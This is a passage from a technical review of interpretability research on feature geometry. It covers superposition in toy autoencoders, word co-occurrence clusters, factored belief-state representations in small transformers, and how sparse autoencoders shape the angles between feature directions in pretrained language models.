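| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.166 | the two groups of 15 share dimensions |
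| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.066 | groups orthogonal |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.016 | groups orthogonal, with some right angles inside them too |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.025 | groups orthogonal |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.033 | groups orthogonal |

The groups do not always get separate subspaces. When each group is off three quarters of the time, both are on together for only 1/16 of the inputs, compared with 9/16 in the original run. Features from different groups then come close to excluding each other, so there is less to gain from keeping them apart. The ten-dimensional network had too little room for four separate subspaces, and the two groups that shared were those with the rarest features. A feature in a group of 15 is on for 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for one in a group of five.

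Separate subspaces are therefore most likely for variables that nearly always have a value, such as the identity of the previous token. A variable that matters only in chess commentary is inactive on almost every input, so a network short of dimensions could store it in dimensions that something else already uses, with little interference.

Huang and Hahn also argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Their own runs cannot separate the two, because the features in an exclusive group of 20 are also sparse: if they take equal turns, each is on at most 5% of the time. The argument is clearer with two features, exactly one of which is on at any time. Each is on half the time, which is hardly sparse, yet a pair of opposite directions reconstructs both without error. If the two features were independent instead, both would be on for a quarter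 of the inputs, and they would partly cancel each time.

The experiment does not show that the blocks would be coherent in a real network. The training data show only that certain features exclude each other, so twenty unrelated topics that never appeared in the same text would produce the same WᵀW as the twenty possible values of one variable. The groups in this toy model look meaningful because the experimenters think of each as a variable, but a language model could also contain groups of unrelated topics, such as marine biology and algebra, that never appear together. The blocks are at least recoverable here, since neighbor distance minimization, the search method that Huang and Hahn propose, found the two subspaces from the activations alone.

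### Co-occurring words in real text

In both of these toy models, the experimenters chose which features were correlated. Prieto and colleagues took the correlations from text instead, in a set-up they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They still used known features, which were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears in the passage and 0 if it doesn't. There were 1,621,198 training examples and 180,133 validation examples. The network was again the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues.

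Under strong compression, with 200 hidden dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters instead of ending up at right angles. The clusters included verbs, names and sports terms, and the cluster of scientific words contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

The explanation that Prieto and colleagues give is constructive interference, which is easiest to follow in an autoencoder without the ReLU. The best such network performs PCA, so WᵀW is the matrix that projects the data onto their top m principal components. Suppose the words are so strongly correlated that all the data lie within those m dimensions. Leaving the bias aside, the reconstruction is then perfect, so the signal |wᵢ|²xᵢ and the interference have to add up to xᵢ, and therefore

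interference on feature i = (1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ

The contributions from all the other words cancel if word i is absent, and if it is present they supply exactly the part of its read-out that its own direction is too short to provide. The simplest case is merged partners with equal strengths, where each supplies half of the other's read-out.

Real text only approximates this condition, so some of the interference does not match the signal, and the ReLU and a negative bias remove part of it. Both mechanisms affect the reconstruction of "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only input word, the trained network gives it a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raise the value, and the other words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contain "Christmas". If "December" appears without "Christmas", the negative bias suppresses the false signal.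 If all twelve months appear, as in a calendar, their contributions almost cancel.

Words about the Beatles depend on context even more. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have a reconstruction score (R²) above 0.5 in real passages, but near zero when each word appears on its own. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average. An analyst who tried to read such a word from its own direction alone would conclude that the network barely represents it.

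January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern, so PCA on the raw word data already arranges the months in a circle. The month directions in a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions also form a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they belong to. No two month directions in this network are orthogonal, yet a purely linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues use the term linear superposition for features that overlap but can still be decoded linearly. They found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, in a second text collection, OpenWebText.

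Not all words work like this. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at a threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder, and more than half of the vocabulary fell below the threshold with either. Most of the words this network stores well therefore depend on filtering out interference.

The clusters are evidence against right angles between related words, but they do not establish claim (3) either. They appear in plots made with UMAP, a method that projects high-dimensional points into a low-dimensional plot and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Such a plot can show that medical words lie close to each other, but not that their span is orthogonal to the span of the sports terms, which a separate subspace would require. A word can also fall in a sensible cluster without being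 stored accurately, since words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters too. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network projects such words onto directions they share with the words they usually occur with, and so places them correctly before it has enough capacity to reconstruct them.

### When right angles give way to clusters

The same data can produce either arrangement. Prieto and colleagues generated artificial examples with twelve on-off features, one for each month. For each example, they picked a point on a circle, with some random noise, and made months closer to that point more likely to be on. They then trained autoencoders with 2 to 12 hidden dimensions.

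With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does, so months that often appear together had overlapping directions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged them in opposite pairs of months that tend to exclude each other. Twelve features need six axes to form such pairs. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own dimension. On artificial data with a figure-of-eight or spherical pattern of correlations, the ReLU network similarly resembled the linear one in two or three dimensions and differed from it when it had more.

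This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Elhage and colleagues. Their networks placed correlated features at right angles when there were two features per dimension, but side by side once there were three. The word autoencoder with 200 dimensions has 50 features per dimension. Its clusters weakened when the hidden layer grew to 800 dimensions, which left 12.5 features per dimension.

Words in the same network change over at different ratios because they differ in frequency and in how strongly they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals. In small networks, both groups had an ordered, overlapping arrangement. As the hidden layer grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer numerals still overlapped. In large enough networks, the months therefore had the arrangement that claim (1) describes. In a network of intermediate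 size, the claim can hold for one group of related features and fail for another.

Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes towards clustering even when there are more dimensions. In the PCA solution, the squared weights add up to m, the number of dimensions, which is 200 for a model with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. If every feature instead has a direction of length 1, they add up to d, the number of features, which is 10,000 in the same model. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the clusters that had faded at 800 dimensions came back.

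Even a small penalty on the weights can favor merging co-occurring features over keeping them at right angles. In the earlier example of two co-occurring pairs in a plane, each on 5% of the time, the loss was 0.0017 with the partners at right angles and 0.0083 with the partners merged. The total squared weight is 4 in the first arrangement and 2 in the second, so if training adds λ times this total to the loss, merging gives the lower total loss once λ passes roughly 0.0035. The right-angle arrangement is optimal for reconstruction loss alone, but language models have usually been trained with some weight decay as well.

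A tight bottleneck and weight decay lead to useful clusters only if the correlations have low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of the variation. Prieto and colleagues explain in a footnote why the earlier experiments with correlated pairs did not reveal this. For two partners with independent strengths, the average square of the sum is seven times that of the difference, but only the difference distinguishes them. PCA with one dimension per pair discards the difference, so the partners become indistinguishable. The twelve months, by contrast, stay distinct with only two principal components, because each has its own place on the circle. The data came closer to low rank when each example covered more text. Each example then contained more words, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's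 output.

The word autoencoders provide little evidence on claim (2), that variables with exclusive values get their own subspaces. A bag of words contains hardly any mutually exclusive groups, since any two words can appear within the same 20 lines, and it does not record variables such as the identity of the previous token. The results do limit how far one can expect right angles between features that occur together. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the range of shapes in the literature that one has to interpret an observed shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features.

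### Storage without computation

These autoencoders are all trained to reconstruct their input, which limits what they can show about modules. Every feature matters separately because the loss penalises errors in each one. In a network trained on another task, later layers might only use whether an animal is present. That network could merge fur, ears and eyes without increasing its loss, even if it had room to keep them apart. An autoencoder also has no further step that uses a block, so an intervention on one block cannot change one behaviour while leaving another alone.

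The mathematics is also unusually simple, because the loss depends on the directions only through WᵀW. Ivanov and colleagues give this as the main reason their toy-model results are so clean. Prieto and colleagues went beyond the autoencoder by training a small transformer to predict, at each position in a text, which words had appeared so far. It developed similar clusters and a circle of months, but its task, like the autoencoder's, is a test of memory.

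Computing with features can take far more dimensions than storing them, so an arrangement that suits storage may not leave enough room for the computation that follows. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. Storing N such features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N. Suppose a network must compute N outputs, each of which indicates whether two particular inputs are both on, and its weights can be set to produce those outputs in any order. If its depth and numerical precision are fixed, its width must grow at least in proportion to √(N log N). For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is a width of about 3,700, compared with 14 dimensions for storage. The bound applies to an architecture that can handle the entire family of tasks, and a network built for one of them may need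 less.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of its inputs instead of reconstructing them. Handling each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With sparse inputs, the trained network shared neurons between features. In one pattern they traced, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a feature excites another feature's output, and another neuron inhibits that output enough for the final ReLU to remove the error. In this network, the angle between two directions doesn't determine whether one feature disturbs another, because a later weight can cancel the disturbance. Elhage and colleagues could not summarise the network with a single matrix like WᵀW, so they examined its neurons.

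A task can also create geometry that input correlations don't predict. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to classify the direction of one American city from another as one of eight compass points. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two inputs occurred together more often than others. The first network still placed the numbers on circles, and the second arranged the cities like a map. Both networks had learned what Prieto and colleagues call value-coding features, which are directions for quantities the task requires, such as sines, cosines and map coordinates.

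They then tested the subspaces by removing parts of the embedding. Keeping only the value-coding subspace, which meant removing more than 90% of the dimensions, lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2% on the map task and from 100% to 94.0% on addition. Removing only that subspace lowered accuracy to 22.4% and 3.1%, respectively. A reconstruction loss cannot provide this kind of functional evidence. The shape of these subspaces, however, depends on the calculation rather than on which features occur together.

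## Transformers trained on synthetic processes with known parts

Unlike the autoencoders in the earlier experiments, which only had to reproduce their input, a language model has to predict the next token. This can require tracking things that never appear in the text directly, such as a speaker's mood. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which several hidden processes jointly determine each token, to test whether next-token prediction alone leads a network to represent each process in its own subspace.

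### What the past reveals about the future

In a hidden Markov process, a system moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each step. Observers see the symbols but not the states. One process in the experiment, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

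An observer who knows these rules can work out how likely each state is. Before the first symbol, the probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is 0, they become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the second symbol is also 0, they change to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and if it is 1, they change to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Shai and colleagues call this list of numbers the predictive vector, because it contains everything about the past symbols that helps to predict later ones. The three entries sum to 1, so every predictive vector lies in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state.

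*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for such shapes inside a transformer by calculating the correct predictive vector for every input, then fitting a linear map from the residual stream to these vectors. A close fit means that the residual stream contains this information in a form a linear map can read. It does not show how the network arranges the triangles of several processes relative to each other.

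### Multiplying dimensions or adding them

Suppose two independent processes run side by side, each with two hidden states. Let p be the probability that the first process is in its first state, and q the same for the second process. A joint representation stores the probability of every combination of states:

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)

These joint probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores only p and q, in orthogonal subspaces, and needs two dimensions. It loses no information, because one can recover the joint probabilities by multiplication.

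It does lose information if the observer's beliefs about the two processes are correlated. Two coins that land independently and two coins that always land the same way both have p = q = 1/2, but the joint probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 for the first pair and 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 for the second.

The difference in dimension grows quickly with the number of processes. For five processes with three states each, the joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

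Processes can influence each other and still have an exact factored representation. When token x arrives, the observer multiplies the predictive vector η by a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales the result so that it sums to 1. Shai and colleagues call the processes conditionally independent if this matrix is a tensor product (written ⊗) of one matrix per process. If η is also a product of one vector per process, then

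(η₁ ⊗ … ⊗ η_N) T⁽ˣ⁾ = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ η_N T_N⁽ˣ⁾

The token may affect all the vectors, but each process's update depends only on the token and that process's previous vector, so a belief that starts out as a product remains a product.

### Five processes behind one token

The training data combine three copies of Mess3 with two copies of Bloch Walk, a process with four symbols. No finite set of hidden states can generate Bloch Walk, but a vector of three numbers summarises its past, and this vector varies within a two-dimensional disc. At every step, each process emits a symbol, and each combination of five symbols has its own token. That makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with the one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only token numbers, which don't show which five symbols each token stands for.

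The main network is a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. Shai and colleagues trained it without weight decay on sequences of eight tokens, and found similar results for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens. A network with a width of 480 also used the factored representation, even though it could hold the 242-dimensional joint one. This check is important because the main network is too narrow for the joint representation and might separate the processes only for that reason.

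In the first experiment, the five processes were independent. Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training. This number fell below 10 early on and then settled at 11, whereas a joint representation would need 135. A linear map recovered the predictive vectors of all five processes.

To find the subspace for each process, Shai and colleagues varied its symbols while holding the other four processes' symbols fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, pooled the data from many settings and applied PCA. For every process, the first two components carried most of the variance and contained the expected triangle or disc. The overlap between two subspaces was then

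overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θs are the angles between matched directions in the two subspaces. Orthogonal subspaces score 0, and a subspace inside another scores 1. Two planes that share a line but are otherwise at right angles score ½. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between the two leading planes dropped markedly during training.

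Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of only 2/120, or about 0.017, so low overlap can easily occur by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the planes overlapped substantially before training, and because nearly all of the trained network's variance lies in about a dozen dimensions, where random planes would overlap by about 0.17.

Shai and colleagues also found that the five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, which they interpret as approximate orthogonality. This is weaker evidence, because the dimensions of subspaces can add up even when the subspaces aren't at right angles. For example, two lines 60 degrees apart span a plane, and data spread equally along both would need two dimensions to reach 95% of the variance.

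The separation is already visible in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors before the first layer. After training, this matrix has about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the token vectors vary in about 12 dimensions. This is the expected number if the three groups of three symbols have two dimensions each and the two groups of four have three each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12). Most of these dimensions each distinguish the symbols of a single process.

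This arrangement matches claim (2), that each mutually exclusive group has its own subspace, because a process emits only one of its symbols at a time. The Mess3 triangles in later layers also match it, although there the network stores probabilities for the three exclusive states. The Bloch Walk discs fit less well because each disc belongs to one variable, but that variable has no list of exclusive states.

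### Processes that influence each other

The second experiment links the five processes in a chain, where each process's symbol selects the rules for the next. For instance, the first Mess3 process can switch the second to rules under which it always leaves its current state. Each token encodes all five symbols, so it determines which rules applied to each process. The processes are no longer independent, but they are conditionally independent given the tokens.

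The network again used the factored representation. Ten dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and a linear map recovered all five predictive vectors. By this account, two variables can be correlated and still have separate subspaces, as long as beliefs about them are independent given the tokens.

However, the experiment is a weaker test of that idea than it may appear. With the chosen parameters, every version of a process has the same long-run average state, which for Mess3 is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first process therefore affects how the second's state changes, but its state at a given moment carries no information about the second's state at that moment. Shai and colleagues describe a chain with correlated states, but only as a worked example on paper.

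They also don't report how much the subspaces overlap for the chain. Their method varies one process at a time, so it requires independent processes. In a chain, a change in one process affects the next. Finding ten dimensions rules out a joint representation, but it doesn't show that the five subspaces are orthogonal.

### Independent processes with noisy tokens

In the third experiment, the processes are independent again, but a noisy channel replaces each token with a random one with probability ε. This prevents an exact factored representation, because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine.

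Suppose two processes each have two equally likely states, and their symbols reveal these states exactly. The channel replaces half of all tokens with one of the four possible tokens at random. An observer who receives the token for (0, 0) should assign a probability of 62.5% to both states being 0, and 12.5% to each other combination. Taken separately, each process has a 75% chance of being in state 0. If the observer then learns that the first process was in state 1, the token must have been noise, so the probability that the second was in state 0 falls to 50%. A factored representation stores only the two separate 75% probabilities, so it can't make this correction.

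Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. At every level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. Up to ε = 0.05, the final result differed only slightly from the one without noise. At higher levels, the activations gradually spread into more dimensions, but the distribution of variance stayed closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

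| Data | Do the processes influence each other? | Is the factored representation exact? | Dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent processes | no | yes | 11 |
| Chain | yes | yes | 10 |
| Independent processes with noisy tokens | no | no | about 10 early on, later more as ε grows |

To predict whether a network will keep the processes separate, it is therefore better to check whether the observer's beliefs about them stay independent after each token. Dependence between the processes themselves is a poor guide, because the chain has dependent processes and a compact representation, while the noisy data have independent processes and, at high noise levels, a larger representation.

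Shai and colleagues interpret the early ten-dimensional stage as an inductive bias, meaning that training tends to favour factored solutions even when a joint one would predict better. Alternatively, networks may learn the few patterns that reduce the loss most before they learn finer corrections. Even without noise, the number of dimensions fell below ten before rising to 11, so a low count early in training is not specific to factoring. It would help to know whether the ten dimensions at high noise already form five separate planes.

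The tendency also appears in recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network of width 32 also needed about ten dimensions for the independent processes, and one of width 64 used about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, spread their activations more widely at small sizes. None of the recurrent networks came close to the joint representation.

### Agents in a feedback loop

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment from the chain, where influence runs in only one direction, to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a small random process whose rules at each step depend on the symbol it receives from another agent. In a loop of two agents, a linear map recovered the beliefs about each with an R² of at least 0.992.

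They also tested how the representation grows with the number of agents in a version of the game "telephone", where each agent passes its symbol to the next. Tracking one agent takes eight dimensions, so a factored representation of N agents has 8N dimensions, while a joint one has 9ᴺ − 1. To reach 95% of the variance with three, four and five agents, a joint representation would need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions. The factored prediction for the same threshold was 2.5 to 11 times smaller, and the trained networks stayed within one dimension of it.

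Another experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues more directly supports the role of the observed tokens. They trained some networks on the symbols of both agents and others on the same process with one agent's symbols hidden. Hiding symbols removes information but also makes the beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. The calculated number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance rose from 8 to about 22. Across five versions of the process, the networks' average rose from 16 to 28 or 27, depending on which agent's symbols were hidden. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons but disappeared when the threshold was 80% of the variance.

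Shai and colleagues only observed activations, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues also changed them. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, then compared the new output with the correct prediction for that mixture of beliefs. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and this target. The edit therefore left the other agent's contribution almost unchanged, which is the containment a module requires. But they made the edit after the last layer, where only the final read-out follows, so the experiment does not test whether earlier edits would stay contained as later layers combine the two beliefs.

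The subspaces in these networks were not orthogonal. For each agent, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated the subspace of directions along which the activation moves when the belief about that agent changes. Between 13% and 58% of such a subspace lay within the other agents' subspaces. This overlap is compatible with accurate reading and editing. For example, let the activation be h = a·u + b·v, where u = (1, 0) and v = (½, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart, so the overlap is cos² 60° = 0.25. The dot product of h with (1, −1/√3) is still exactly a, because this vector is perpendicular to v. Adding a multiple of u to h also changes a without changing b.

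No rotation would put these parts on different axes, so in Saha, Bergen and Khosla's terms they belong to the level that only a general linear map can separate. It is unclear why they overlap more than the subspaces that Shai and colleagues found. The cause may be that the agents interact, but Ehrlich and colleagues also measured the subspaces differently and had no independent processes for comparison.

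Editing worked much less well in two loops that contained a process called the simple nonunifilar source (SNS). In one of them, replacing the belief about the other agent left the output further from the target than it was without the edit. Ehrlich and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that overlap does not explain it, because editing worked in other loops with similar overlap.

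One possible cause is correlation between the agents' states. Among the processes used for editing, SNS is the only one whose long-run distribution over states depends on the symbol it receives. The long-run probability of its first state ranges from about 42% to 62.5%, depending on that symbol. These loops may therefore be the only ones with the kind of correlation that the chain lacked. But SNS is also unusual in other ways, such as having a symbol that reveals its state with certainty, so testing this explanation would need a separate experiment.

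### Plenty of room and known parts

In all these experiments, the factored representation needs far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. Five processes use about 11 of 120 dimensions, so the network has ample room to keep them separate. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a network has more variables than it can store separately. In Huang and Hahn's toy autoencoder, some groups began to share dimensions when dimensions were scarce.

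The triangles are not evidence of superposition either, although each fits three states into two dimensions. A network without superposition could give the three states orthogonal directions in three dimensions, with each state's probability setting the activation along its direction. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the activations would still form a flat triangle, and PCA would find only two dimensions after subtracting the mean.

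Other aspects of the set-up favour separate subspaces. Every process emits a symbol at every step, whereas many variables in real text are rarely active, which makes separate subspaces less useful for them. Both teams also trained without weight decay, and weight decay encouraged overlap in the word autoencoders.

The experimenters also knew the correct parts in advance. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback, so finding such a description is not evidence that the parts are natural. The description saves dimensions only if the parts are small, and we don't yet know which description a transformer would use when several are available.

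In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tried to find the parts without being given them. He trained a small transformer on another combination of five hidden processes with 432 tokens. He then grouped the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder into low-dimensional subspaces and looked for triangles and similar shapes in each. The method recovered all five processes, but with an average R² of only 0.61. Levinson describes his results from the pretrained language model Gemma-2-9B as preliminary.

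## Feature directions observed in pretrained language models

In the toy models and synthetic processes, the experimenters knew what the network had to represent. Nobody knows the true features of a pretrained language model, so researchers first have to estimate the feature directions, and their method can affect the angles they measure.

### How orthogonal are random directions?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, their cosine averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. Pythia-160M, a small language model, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the typical cosine is 0.036, which corresponds to an angle about two degrees from a right angle. A cosine this small between two features is therefore not evidence that training separated them.

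In d-dimensional space, a k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of a random direction. For 64 out of 768 dimensions, the share is 8.3%. If the subspace for one variable captures 8% of the squared length of an unrelated feature's direction, the two are therefore no more separate than expected by chance.

Chance also produces some large overlaps. A dictionary of 16,384 directions contains 134 million pairs. If the directions were random, the largest cosine among those pairs would still be about 0.2, so a few overlaps of that size are weak evidence of structure.

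A set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can't be much closer to orthogonal overall than random directions are. By Welch's bound, their root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.035. The average overlap therefore can't be used to test claim (1), that the members of a co-occurring set are orthogonal to each other. A better test is whether pairs that are often active together overlap less than other pairs.

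### Features active in the same passages

Most estimates of feature directions come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) examined whether SAE features that fire together also point in similar directions. The SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. On average, 41 features were active at each token.

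They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same block. From these counts, they calculated how strongly each pair of features was associated. They then used spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, to divide the features into what they call lobes. This step did not use the features' directions. Separately, they clustered the same features by cosine similarity alone.

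Li and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that features which fire together are scattered evenly through activation space. They measured the mutual information between features' lobes and their geometric clusters, corrected for chance agreement, and found it was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On the 20% of features held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

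The lobes are easy to interpret. When Li and colleagues divided the features into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English features split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

However, the standard deviations measure how unlikely the agreement is to arise by chance, and with thousands of features even a weak agreement is very unlikely to do so. Suppose 16,384 features fall into two equal lobes and two equal geometric clusters. If the groupings were unrelated, their mutual information would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00004. Mutual information 954 standard deviations above chance would then be about 0.04, which is 6% of the maximum of 0.69.

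Features can also form recognisable lobes while almost all pairs stay nearly orthogonal. For example, the features in one lobe might have a component of +0.1 along some axis and those in the other −0.1, with otherwise random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, random variation along an axis is about 0.02, so a classifier that has learned the axis would sort almost every feature into the correct lobe. But the average cosine between two features in the same lobe would be only 0.01, less than the typical size of a random cosine.

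The lobes are also poor candidates for orthogonal blocks, because three lobes would average more than 5,000 features each, enough for each to span all 2,304 dimensions. Li and colleagues did not test whether the spans are orthogonal, so their result doesn't support claim (3), that each co-occurring set has its own subspace.

### Same passage or same token

In the toy models, co-occurring features tended to have orthogonal directions, but the features that Li and colleagues found to co-occur tend to lie near each other. Part of the difference is in the definition of co-occurrence. In a toy autoencoder, two features co-occur if both are on in the same activation vector, and one can interfere with reading out the other only when this happens. Li and colleagues also counted features as co-occurring when they fired 200 tokens apart, in different activation vectors.

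Counting co-occurrence by block and by token can lead to opposite conclusions. In code, a feature for opening brackets and a feature for closing brackets would both fire in nearly every block, so they co-occur almost perfectly by the block count. But they may never fire on the same token, which would make them mutually exclusive by the token count, and the toy models would then predict that they can share dimensions. Many features for alternative values of one variable behave like this, because those values tend to appear in the same kinds of text.

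Long blocks also make co-occurrence far more common. If activity were spread evenly over features and tokens, each feature would be active at 0.25% of tokens but in 47% of the 256-token blocks. Real features fire in bursts, which lowers the 47% figure, but most co-occurrences in such blocks would still be between features active at different tokens.

Li and colleagues wanted to study which features belong to the same kind of document, and the block count is a reasonable choice for that. But testing claim (1) requires counting co-occurrence token by token.

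### Overlap that has an effect

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured co-occurrence in this way. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens at which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths at those tokens. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are never active together have an effective interference of 0. Two features with a cosine of only 0.05, active together at 10% of tokens with an average product of 4, have an effective interference of 0.02.

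Costa and Tolooshams call positive values of Iᵢⱼ constructive and negative values destructive. The terms have a narrower meaning here than in the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, where constructive interference improved the reconstruction. A positive Iᵢⱼ means only that the overlap makes the reconstructed vector longer than the two features would make it separately, which may or may not bring it closer to the original activation.

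The SAEs had 16,384 features, of which about 40 were active at each token. The average pair of features was therefore active together at about six in every million tokens, so most overlaps between feature directions in such a dictionary almost never have an effect.

### How an SAE can create right angles

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates the strength z of each feature from the activation x, and a decoder, which adds up the feature directions in proportion to these strengths:

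z = σ(Wᵀx + b), x̂ = Dz

The columns of D are the feature directions, and σ sets all but a few strengths to zero. Costa and Tolooshams start with a restricted version in which the encoder and decoder are tied (W = D), every direction has length 1, and there is no bias b. They show that training this version pushes the directions of features that are active together towards right angles.

Consider an input with two active features. Because the encoder is tied, it reads their strengths by dot products, so z = Dᵀx, with D restricted to those two features. The strengths that give the best reconstruction leave an error at right angles to both directions, which means that Dᵀ(x − Dz) = 0. Together, the two conditions require

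z = DᵀDz

The first row of this equation is z₁ = z₁ + ρz₂. Since z₂ is not zero, ρ has to be zero.

With three active features, the first row becomes ρ₁₂z₂ + ρ₁₃z₃ = 0, so a positive overlap can cancel a negative one on a particular input. If the strengths vary enough between inputs, no fixed set of nonzero overlaps can cancel every time, and the directions again have to be orthogonal. The argument applies only to features that are active together, so the full dictionary can still contain far more features than dimensions. This is the local almost-orthogonal basis of Elhage and colleagues, but here it arises in the tool used to study the model.

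Costa and Tolooshams also calculate how one step of training changes the angle between two active features. To first order, the step changes ρ by

−2ηρ |z₁d₁ − z₂d₂|²

where η is the step size and d₁ and d₂ are the two directions. The change always moves ρ towards zero, and a pair receives this push only when both features are active. The calculation covers a single small step with two active features, so it does not prove that a full training run ends at right angles.

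Other encoders can tolerate overlap. Take two directions with a cosine of 0.5, and suppose the activation is d₁ + d₂, so the correct strengths are 1 and 1. The tied encoder reads 1.5 for both, because each feature adds half of its strength to the other's read-out. A bias of −0.5 corrects this, and so does multiplying each read-out by a gain of 2/3. If the correct strengths are instead 1 and 2, neither correction is exact, because both only compensate for the average interference. An encoder with its own directions can be exact in both cases:

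| Encoder | Read-outs when the correct strengths are 1 and 1 | Read-outs when they are 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Tied, with bias −0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Tied, with gain 2/3 | 1 and 1 | 1.33 and 1.67 |
| Separate directions | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

The separate encoder reads the first feature with a vector perpendicular to the second feature's direction, as in the example of two overlapping agents in the feedback experiments. The encoder can't do this perfectly for every combination of active features, because each combination requires a different reading vector and the SAE has only one per feature.

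The toy autoencoder is tied in the same way, which is one reason it benefits from right angles. The later layers of a transformer aren't tied this way, so they could read overlapping features exactly. Right angles would still reduce random interference from other features there. In the example, the reading vector has a squared length of 4/3 instead of 1, which makes the variance of that interference one third larger.

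### The results on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used four common types (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features small, and trained each type with five kinds of encoder. Each SAE was trained on 200 million tokens.

In the tied SAEs without bias or gain, the pairs with the most joint activity had cosines near zero or slightly negative, as the theory predicts. The total squared overlap of all pairs rose during training, so the dictionary as a whole became less orthogonal, but the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training reduced the overlaps that caused interference, while the others grew.

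When the SAE also had a bias, a gain or a separate encoder, some of the feature pairs that were most active together had clearly positive cosines instead. Separate encoders increased positive interference the most. In those SAEs, the positive and negative cross-terms together were roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction, and their net contribution was about 15–25%. But the encoder's reading vectors were nearly perpendicular to the directions of the features that most often fired alongside their own, so directions could overlap in the decoder without distorting the encoder's estimates of feature strength.

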